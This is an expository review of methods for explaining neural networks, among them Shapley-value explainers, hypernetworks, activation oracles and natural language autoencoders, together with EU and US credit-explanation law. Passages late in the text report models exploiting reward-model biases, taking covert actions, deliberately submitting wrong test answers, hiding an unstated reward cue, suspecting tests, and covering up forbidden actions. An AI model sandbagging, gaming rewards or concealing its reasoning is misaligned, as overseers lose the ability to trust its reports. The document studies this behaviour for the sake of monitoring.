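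The I-Net's tree for the same network split clients sensibly, by whether their latest payment was at least three months late, and its fidelity was 75.8%. A tree that predicts default for nearly everyone matched the network on 25.3% of clients, so the network must have predicted default for about a quarter of them. A rule that never predicts default would then reach about 74.7%, almost as high as the I-Net's tree. The tree with the false rule also did unusually badly for its sampling method, which averaged 69.2% on this dataset, while uniform sampling averaged 74.8%. The case is good evidence that high fidelity on invented inputs can be worthless, but weak evidence that the I-Net found what the network had learned.

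### A linear model for each record

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another model. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Breaking the Paradox of Explainable Deep Learning*, trained one that receives a record x and writes a linear model for it:

score(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

The weights w and the bias b can differ for every record. Training minimises the errors of these linear models plus a penalty on the size of their weights and biases. Each feature's share is its weight times its value. The linear model makes the decision, so there is no separate network whose output could differ from its own. For the same reason, the method can't explain a network that a bank already uses.

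On 35 classification tasks, the hypernetwork was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same design and took almost the same time to train. On synthetic data, its shares had a correlation with the Shapley values of 0.999 for a linear true function, 0.875 for a piecewise one and 0.741 for a smoothly nonlinear one. *HyConEx* (2025) describes a hypernetwork classifier that also produces counterfactuals.

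The weights can still mislead, because training checks only each record's own score. Many linear models give applicant A the correct score of −2. One is 2 − debt, which also correctly predicts how the score changes if A pays off a little. Another is −0.5·debt, which suggests that paying off 10,000 would add only half a point. A hypernetwork could produce −0.5·debt for A and −0.33·debt for someone with the same income and a debt of 3, and both scores would be right. The penalty even favours −0.5·debt, whose weight has a size of 0.5, over 2 − debt, whose numbers have a total size of 3. Kadra and colleagues reply that one shared network tends to produce similar models for similar records. In their two-feature example, the model produced for one point also classified its neighbours correctly.

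*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents ShapPFN, a model that outputs a base value and one share per feature and adds them up to make its prediction. When the model was trained only to predict well, its shares had an average R² of 0.18 against those from KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method for Shapley values. Sena and Azevedo then added a loss that compares the shares of randomly chosen features with the model's average output when only those features keep their values. R² rose to 0.96, and the predictions stayed as accurate as those of a similar model without shares. Explaining 50 records took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

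### Predicting Shapley values in one pass

Explainers can also learn the Shapley values of an existing network. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained theirs without a single correct Shapley value to copy. For a record x, the loss is

average over S of [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

As before, v(S) is the average score when only the features in S have the record's values. The sum is over the shares φᵢ that the explainer gives to the features in S. The sets S are random, and very small and very large ones count most. Among all shares that add up to the whole gap in score, the Shapley values minimize this loss.

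We can check this with A and the approved applicant who earns 5 and owes 1. Changing only income lowers the score from 9 to 5, and changing only debt lowers it from 9 to 0. Minimizing the loss alone gives shares of −4 and −9, which add up to −13, but the gap between the two scores is −11. Splitting the difference of 2 equally between the shares gives −3 and −8, the Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues apply the same correction to their explainer's output. They train it on many records at once so that it can use what it learns about one applicant for similar ones.

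The results are approximate. On three tables with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the network per record to get as close to the true values as FastSHAP did in one pass. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500. For 1,000 small photographs, FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes and KernelSHAP took 454. Training the explainer took another 694 minutes, so FastSHAP saved time only after about 1,500 photographs. On another image dataset, the break-even point was about 135. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that training FastSHAP with an explainer built on a language model was unstable and took three days on a powerful graphics processor.

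*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced the special loss with ordinary training on rough estimates that take little compute. For A, each random order of changing the two entries gives one such estimate. An explainer trained to minimise squared error against many of these estimates learns their average, which is the Shapley values. This works only if the estimates are right on average. When Covert and colleagues used an estimator with a systematic error, the explainer did poorly.

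When trained on good estimates, the explainer for photographs was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the training estimates had used roughly a tenth as many. With the same total computation, it was more accurate than separate estimates for each image, even with only 250 images, and about as accurate as FastSHAP.

### The designers' data stay in the explainer

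An I-Net needs no data when someone uses it because its designers chose data when they trained it. A network's weights alone don't show where its training rows lay, so the I-Net can only estimate this from the combinations of weights and data in its own training. These estimates can be good, since training leaves traces in the weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image networks, then trained other classifiers to predict from a network's weights which of five datasets it was trained on and how it was trained. Even short stretches of weights were enough to predict much of this, but the classifiers always chose from options included in their training.

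Marton and colleagues show how much the training data affect the fidelity of I-Nets. An earlier method generated synthetic data from random functions of the same kind as the surrogate, with uniformly distributed inputs. I-Nets trained that way had an average fidelity of 50.7% for ordinary trees on the eight real datasets, worse than any of the random-input surrogates. On a dataset of house loans, the new synthetic data raised fidelity from 13.1% to 100%. The new data also contain assumptions. For example, the two classes are equally common, and the program chooses each column's distribution independently, although real incomes and debts usually depend on each other.

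The network's design is another assumption. This I-Net has a fixed number of inputs, so it accepts only networks with a set number of weights. Adding one hidden unit to the credit network would turn its nine numbers into thirteen. Swapping the surplus and debt units would reorder the numbers without changing any score, but the I-Net might return a different tree. Equivariant networks, which Ahmed lists among earlier approaches to reading weights, can avoid this ordering problem by design.

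By default, FastSHAP learns conditional Shapley values, so it would divide responsibility between debt and the repayment column, even though the network ignores repayment. If the bank wants the reference population to include only applicants it approved, it has to train another explainer. An applicant who sees only the shares can't tell which comparison the explainer learned.

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) relies most heavily on such assumptions. It receives a table of records with the network's outputs, but no weights, and it can't query the network. Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained it on tables from randomly generated causal models, together with small networks fitted to those tables and the networks' Shapley values. On 11 real datasets, its estimates had correlations between 0.10 and 0.90 with the exact Shapley values of a random forest, a model that averages many decision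 trees. A general tabular model given ten correct explanations did better on seven of the datasets.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe ExplainerPFN's explanations as true to the data rather than to the model, because models with identical outputs can have different Shapley values. Suppose one bank's network uses debt and another's uses repayment, and both give every real applicant the same score. ExplainerPFN has to give the same Shapley values for both networks, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

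| Explainer | Receives | Returns | Data for training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-Net | The network's weights | Decision tree | Synthetic tables and networks trained on them |
| Hypernetwork | The record | Linear model that makes the decision | Records with known outcomes |
| FastSHAP | The record | Shapley values | Records and the network's answers to altered versions |
| ExplainerPFN | A table of records and outputs | Estimated Shapley values | Synthetic tables, networks and their Shapley values |

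#### When the records change

An explainer can become wrong when the data change, even if the network stays the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves this for any single model that simplifies another. Suppose the simpler model's loss is within ε₀ of the original's on the usual records but higher by δ in some rare region. If a share (Δ + ε₀)/δ of the records moves into that region, the simpler model's overall loss exceeds the original's by at least Δ. With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a shift of 22% of the records is enough to make the gap at least 0.1. A recession could cause such a shift for a bank's explainer by bringing in many applicants of a kind that used to be rare.

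*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a small network as the explainer. The explainer's faithfulness fell steadily as the network's inputs moved further from those in training. A version that adapted to the new inputs stayed almost as faithful as before.

### How large a network they can explain

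Weight readers are still limited to small networks. The networks of Eilertsen and colleagues had between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The language model that Kabra and colleagues trained to read weights has 3 billion weights, but the networks it checked for hidden triggers had about 2,000. A reader's input grows with the network, and every training example is a trained network, so an I-Net for large language models would need a large collection of them to train on. *Imprint Reader* (2026) avoids part of this problem by reading only the changes that further training makes to a model's weights, which it describes in words.

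Explainers that take records as input don't have this limit, because they learn from the network's outputs. Jethani and colleagues explained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The number of features limits these explainers more. The image explainers divide a picture into 196 patches instead of using single pixels. Sena and Azevedo pretrained ShapPFN on 256,000 synthetic datasets with two to five features and compared its shares with KernelSHAP's only on tables of up to 11 columns. Fonseca and Stoyanovich found that their explainer got worse mainly as the number of features grew.

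### Explainer error or odd network?

If an explainer indicates that A's debt counted in A's favour, the network may really treat the debt this way, as the altered credit network did for debts between 73,000 and 74,000, or the explainer may be wrong. We can find out which by running the network, but not from the explanation alone.

For a tree, a useful first check is whether it gives the record the same decision as the network. Someone who asks about an individual decision has at least one real record, so they can make this check even without the training data, which Marton and colleagues say is needed to tell whether a surrogate contains a misconception. The tree with the rule about 373,000 predicted default for nearly everyone, while the network did so for about a quarter of clients. For roughly three clients in four, one comparison would have shown that the tree was wrong about the network.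 Agreement would prove less, since fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

FastSHAP's correction makes the Shapley values add up to the right total even when the individual values are wrong, so checking the total can't reveal errors. If the explainer gave shares of −1 and −2 for A, the correction would turn them into −5 and −6, which add up to −11. These are closer to the true values of −3 and −8 but still wrong. The reliable check is to compute the record's values with a slower method, using the same reference population.

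Doing so for every record would cancel the gain in speed. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, therefore try to predict which explanations are bad. In their example, a language model classified a pizza review as negative. The fast explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". They propose two warning signs:

- Several explainers, trained in the same way from different random starting points, disagree about the record.
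- Another network, trained on the differences between fast and slow explanations, predicts a large error.

When a record has a warning, the method computes a slower estimate and combines it with the fast one. Disagreement between explainers reveals errors that depend on the random initialization, but explainers trained on the same unsuitable data can agree on a wrong explanation.

Some explainers choose a few features and are judged by whether a second model can predict the outcome from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that when the two train together, the choice of features can itself encode the outcome. For example, an explainer could select income for every approval and debt for every refusal, and the second model could then ignore the values and infer the decision from which feature it received. Their check, EVAL-X, can detect this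 because it uses a separately trained model that estimates the outcome from any subset of the features.

Tests with known answers can show whether an explainer reports oddities that a network doesn't have or misses ones that it does. *Imprint Reader* includes cases in which the weights did not change or changed only at random, to test whether the reader describes a change that isn't there. The bank could test for missed oddities by adding the bonus for debts between 73,000 and 74,000 to a copy of its network and explaining an applicant who owes 73,500. An explainer trained on ordinary applicants may well miss the bonus, because so few of them have debts in that range that ignoring it hardly affects the average loss.

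## Language models that explain a network's internal activity

Trees and lists of shares work well for explaining a decision based on a form with 20 entries, but someone who asks why a language model answered an English message in Russian would rather have a sentence. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models that are given the activations another model, the target model, computed for one prompt and describe them in words.

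For the credit network, such an explainer would receive A's two hidden activations, 0 and 3. These show that A owes 4 and earns at most 4. They don't show that A earns 3, because an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 4 produces the same pair. An explainer might still guess "3", correctly, because most applicants with these activations in its training data earned about that much. Much of the work on these explainers aims to distinguish such guesses from what can be read from the activations.

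### How activations enter a prompt

The layers of a language model all read from, and add to, one running list of numbers per token, called the residual stream. An activation vector is this list at one token and one layer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, pass such vectors to an explainer in four steps:

1. Run the target model on the prompt and save the vectors at some or all of its tokens, at a layer partway through the model.
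2. Write a second prompt for the explainer. It contains the layer number, one placeholder (a question mark) for each saved vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the explainer on the second prompt. After its second layer, add each saved vector to the explainer's own vector at the corresponding placeholder.
4. Read the explainer's answer.

If h is the explainer's vector at a placeholder, v is the saved vector and ‖·‖ is a vector's length, the sum in step 3 is

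h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives vectors from any layer the same strength, but it discards the length of v. In the credit network, someone who earns 3 and owes 7 has activations of 0 and 6, which point in the same direction as A's 0 and 3, so the explainer could not tell the two debts apart. Rescaling a vector with thousands of numbers probably loses much less information.

The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, so it already works with vectors of this kind, but it handles them poorly without further training. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted averaged vectors from scientific documents into prompts for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. Asked to continue a scientific abstract, it produced text that retained a weak trace of the topic, but 100 of 500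 attempts collapsed into repetition.

### Training on questions with known answers

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced a training method called LatentQA in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model some trait, along with a question about the trait and its answer. For example, the control prompt might tell the target to act like a pirate, and the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" The explainer receives the target's activations from the conversation and learns to give the answer, which the researchers know because they planted the trait.

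The survey casts doubt on how far this skill generalises beyond the training questions. The Doc2LoRA team planned to use LatentQA as a comparison but could not reproduce it from the released code and model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- The LatentQA questions about control prompts.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
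- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the vectors came from.

The last kind needs no written answers, so it can come from any text. Training for a target network with 8 billion weights took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

The team then tested the oracles on target models that held information that was not in the prompt. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. In another, a model followed an encoded instruction and concealed it. In a third, the team trained models on biographies of 100 made-up people and then showed the models only a sentence with a person's name, and the oracle had to supply facts such as that person's favourite food.

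| Test | Oracle (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21 | 4 (best other white-box method) |
| Concealed instruction | 59 | 52 (best other white-box method) |
| Facts about invented people, three open models | about 14 | about 5 (untrained copy) |

These comparisons are with other methods that read activations. The best black-box method had the target model complete a message that began "The secret is…", and the oracles matched or beat it on two of three tests with secrets. On the third test in the table, asking the target model worked far better than reading its activations. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but were near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The facts may therefore be only weakly present in the activations at a person's name, which would limit any explainer that reads them.

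The main training phase in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses web text, so it doesn't require written questions. An encoder compresses the target's activations into a small number of active "concepts", and a decoder must use these concepts to predict the text that follows. A person can also inspect the concepts behind an answer. However, training rewards the encoder only for information that helps predict the next passage, so the encoder may discard other information in the activations.

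### Answers that the prompt alone would give

An explainer can answer many questions about a prompt without learning anything about how the target processed it. It can roughly reconstruct the prompt and then answer as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. If the prompt is an angry review, the answer "the model has recognised a negative sentiment" would seem correct whatever the target did with the review.

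The most direct check is to train a second reader in the same way but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, did this once, early in their project, and the reader performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, an oracle could still show whether a particular vector contains some information, but it would be no more useful for monitoring than reading the text. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of activations, but didn't significantly beat them.

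The activations did help on one task, in which the oracle had to explain why a model was about to revise its line of reasoning. A grader scored the answers out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 when it received only the last token's vector and 2.10 when it received the vectors of the last 50 tokens. The target model, which answered the same question after reading the full text, scored the same as the oracle with about 20 tokens and lower than the oracle with 50. An explainer that receives a single vector may therefore fail because the information is spread over many tokens.

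Bauer and colleagues attribute some of the guessing to the LatentQA questions. Many of these are about details of a complicated control prompt that the vectors may not contain, so training can reward a plausible guess. The researchers replaced these questions with new ones based on the target's written reasoning. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split each piece of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. These are questions that the text of the first part does not answer, but whose answers the target might already represent by the end of that part.

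This change alone raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding vectors from five neighbouring layers, more text written by the target and a stronger insertion raised it to 0.435. The score on tests for invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but the team finds that oracles still often invent things.

#### Controls for invented answers

Changing the activations while keeping the words the same tests whether an explainer uses the activations. Bauer and colleagues give the explainer activation vectors from identical tokens that follow different contexts. For example, "that was quick" could follow a complaint about a hurried doctor or praise for a delivery. An explainer that gives the same answer in both cases is responding to the words, not the activations.

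Held-out facts, like those about the invented people, test the opposite possibility. Since the answer is not in the prompt, even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt would not reveal it. These tests show what an explainer can do, but not whether a particular answer about a new prompt is true.

The simplest way to check a single answer is to ask the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This check can't detect a guess that the explainer makes every time. For example, an explainer that has learned that people like A usually earn 3 could give that answer in all ten samples.

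Some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, and one was right only 50% of the time on a test for flattery, no better than chance. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for flattering replies than for non-flattering ones in 83% of comparisons.

### Text that has to rebuild the activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training itself. Their method, from Anthropic, uses two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector. Training minimises

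L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

where h is the original vector, z is the text and r(z) is the reconstruction. Nobody has to write questions or know the right answers. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average vector, so an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

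The credit network shows what a middling value can hide. The activations are (0, 3) for A, (1, 1) for B and (2, 3) for C. Suppose the verbalizer reports each applicant's debt and never mentions income. The reconstructor can then recover the debt unit exactly but has to guess the average, 1, for the surplus unit. The average squared error is 0.67 and the variance is 1.56, so the FVE is 0.57. Yet the missing part is the whole difference between A's refusal and C's approval. (Anthropic's method rescales every vector to length 1 first, which this example leaves out.)

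Training from plain copies was unstable because the verbalizer had never received such vectors as input and wrote nonsense. So the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the team paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get worse during training.

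#### False details in useful texts

The verbalizer often generates false statements about the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, its output included the name of a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant through training.

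Reconstruction offers only weak protection against false statements. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual statements. The credit network suggests that this is partly because different inputs can produce the same activations. "Debt 4, income 3" and "debt 4, income 1" both lead to the activations 0 and 3, so a verbalizer can get A's income wrong without making the reconstruction worse. Readers can check statements about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no such text for checking statements about the model's internal processing, which is what they most want to know about.

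The team also concedes that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all five of its tests with known answers, so the tests can show that one version of the method is better than another, but not that the method beats reading the prompt.

#### Editing the text to test it

Researchers can use the reconstructor to test whether a described idea affects the output. When given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house"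 became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled.

This is activation patching with an edited sentence instead of a second record. For A, changing "earns no more than they owe" to "earns 2 more than they owe" would turn the activations (0, 3) into (2, 3). The score would then be 2 and the bank would approve, as it did when the surplus unit took its value from C. Without such a test, a correct text shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it in its decision.

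#### From a strange reply to its cause

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such prompt, the texts describing the model's activations called the user a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with a reply in the original language, and it confirmed the cause by finding such examples. The team didn't need a training-data attribution method to find them, but it also didn't measure how much each example contributed.

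In a more controlled test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model, a model that scores replies during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover, without access to the training data, that exploiting these biases was the root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found individual biases but not what connected them.

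The explanations depended heavily on the choice of layer. Those from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never the reward model, while those from one trained just before the midpoint did mention the reward model. When an explanation omits something, the explainer may therefore have read the wrong layer.

#### Asking about something or letting the explainer choose

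Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an explainer's unprompted statement is stronger evidence than its answer to a question. An explainer asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, can take the idea from the question. The researchers saw this happen when they trained their verbalizer to answer questions. Rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 points. When asked about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, one explainer invented an unrelated theory that users pick the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

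A simpler readout is less able to add content that isn't in the activations. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey uses one fixed linear map per layer to turn an activation vector into a list of concepts. To compute each map, the method groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. But a linear map can miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, and the reader must still work out how the listed concepts relate.

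### Asking the model itself

A language model can also explain its own decision. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, such explanations helped only when they were truthful. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which seems to provide an explanation without extra work.

This reasoning can affect what a model does. In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research altered models' reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about possibly being in a test, and fewer when they added such remarks. But the reasoning did not always match the final answer. One model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. The models also used words such as "marinade" and "watchers" in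 their reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The texts for its activations did mention the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in one of these texts and pushed the activations to match, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public interface.

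Omissions also appear in less artificial settings. The team looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, both in its reasoning and in texts for 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript:

| Transcripts | Signs in the activation texts | Signs in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 16 safety and capability evaluations | Above 5% of transcripts in 10 evaluations | Above 5% of transcripts in 1 evaluation |
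| 50 ordinary coding sessions | 4%, both about designing evaluations | Not the comparison of interest |

In seven of the ten evaluations, the model never said it suspected a test. The activation texts also missed some cases. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning revealed suspicion more often than the activation texts did, because the texts covered only 50 of the reply's thousands of tokens. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

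The team points out two problems with simply asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The model could work out the answer from the whole transcript, including clues it had not put together earlier, and the method relies on an honest reply. The first problem affects any explanation that a model gives after its decision, including an explanation for refusing a loan.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and others (2025) trained models to explain parts of their own computation, such as what an internal feature responds to or what effect a patching experiment has. The correct answers come from experiments rather than from people's opinions of what sounds reasonable, which can make the explanations easier to check. Models explained their own computations better than another model did, which suggests that their answers drew on more than general knowledge about language models.

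### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards monitoring and investigations. Models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been considering at the time.

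Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Activation readers suit this work because they can suggest explanations that investigators would not have thought to test, as with the Russian replies. In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The activation texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

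The language models that describe activations in the most detail need a lot of compute, which limits how widely they can be used. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

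Lindsey writes that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's activations directly. If activation readers are used this way, their omissions are a bigger problem than their false alarms, because a person can check a false alarm against the transcript but has nothing to check when the reader misses a suspicion the model never wrote down.

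## What the law requires and how people use explanations

In the European Union and the United States, a bank must give many refused applicants an explanation. The laws specify what the applicant has to learn, but not which method the bank must use. This requirement determines whether the bank needs the network's weights, a reference population, its past loans, or only a way to run the network again.

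### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK that information. The company had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret freed it from disclosing more.

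A federal court ruled in 2019 that this was too little to show how the score came about. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so, and CK turned to Vienna's administrative court. That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula that produced the score;
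- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, as a check on the explanation. The court had reason to want this check, because the information CK had received implied very good credit standing, but the actual assessment found CK unable to afford €10 a month.

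The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court said the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the dispute went back to Vienna, and the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

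Such a statement is a counterfactual. For applicant A, it could read: "With a debt of 26,700 instead of 40,000, you would have got the loan." The judgment has no rule for choosing among the possible changes, so the bank could instead tell A that a raise of 20,000 would have been enough, which may be less useful to A. The statement also applies only to the network as it was on the day of the refusal, so if the bank retrains it, A could pay off 13,300 and still not get the loan. Because the Court wants people to understand which of their data the system used, a statement that mentions only debt would also need a list of the other inputs.

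The "equal weight" account gave CK an unfaithful explanation. The result the company reported to CK contradicted the one the operator acted on, and the Court held that the company must explain how the actual result came about. A bank that uses a surrogate can also explain the wrong result. The linear surrogate fitted to widely spaced test applications approved A, so its coefficients would explain an approval that A never received.

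#### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court rather than withhold it. The authority or court weighs the interests in that case. The Court found that the GDPR precludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

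This procedure suits the methods that depend on other customers' records. A bank could give the authority the records of its reference population, and the authority could recompute A's Shapley values without showing A anyone's income or debt. The authority may still decide that A should see part of the material.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court had already ruled that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

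### Principal reasons in US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers refusals by people as well as by software. *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, quotes its requirement that the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so A's score of −2 does not count as a reason under the regulation.

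The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule. The text in force in August 2026 includes these points:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
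- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.
- The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The example is the age of a car.
- Naming the key factors behind a credit score that the lender obtained does not replace the lender's own reasons for refusing.

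The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

This method fits a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose applicant A gets 20 points for income and 10 for debt, while narrowly approved applicants average 24 and 27. A falls 4 points short on income and 17 short on debt, so debt ranks first among the reasons. The lender needs to store only one average per factor, and the interpretation allows it to calculate these averages while developing the system.

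A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor. The surplus unit in the credit network combines income and debt, so the bank has to construct the factor scores, for example as Shapley values. Suppose the narrowly approved group consists of one applicant who earns 5 and owes 4 and another who earns 3 and owes 2.67. Both score 0. Income accounts for all of A's 2-point shortfall relative to the first applicant, and debt accounts for all of it relative to the second. Averaged over the group, income and debt each get −1, so the notice should list both.

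The interpretation lets the lender choose between the two groups, and this choice can reverse the reasons, as it did in A's comparisons with B and C. But the interpretation requires reasons from a credit scoring system to relate only to factors that the system scored. Conditional Shapley values and Titan's percentile tables can break this rule by citing the monthly repayment, which the network doesn't use. Marginal Shapley values follow the rule, although sampling can still change the leading reason from one run to the next.

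#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023) summarises two CFPB circulars on how these rules apply to AI. The 2022 circular stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The 2023 circular added that lenders can't tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason, and must give that reason even if it surprises or angers the applicant.

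The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. But Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in effect, and the requirement to describe the factors actually scored has no exception for complex models. The withdrawals mainly make it less clear how the bureau would read that requirement.

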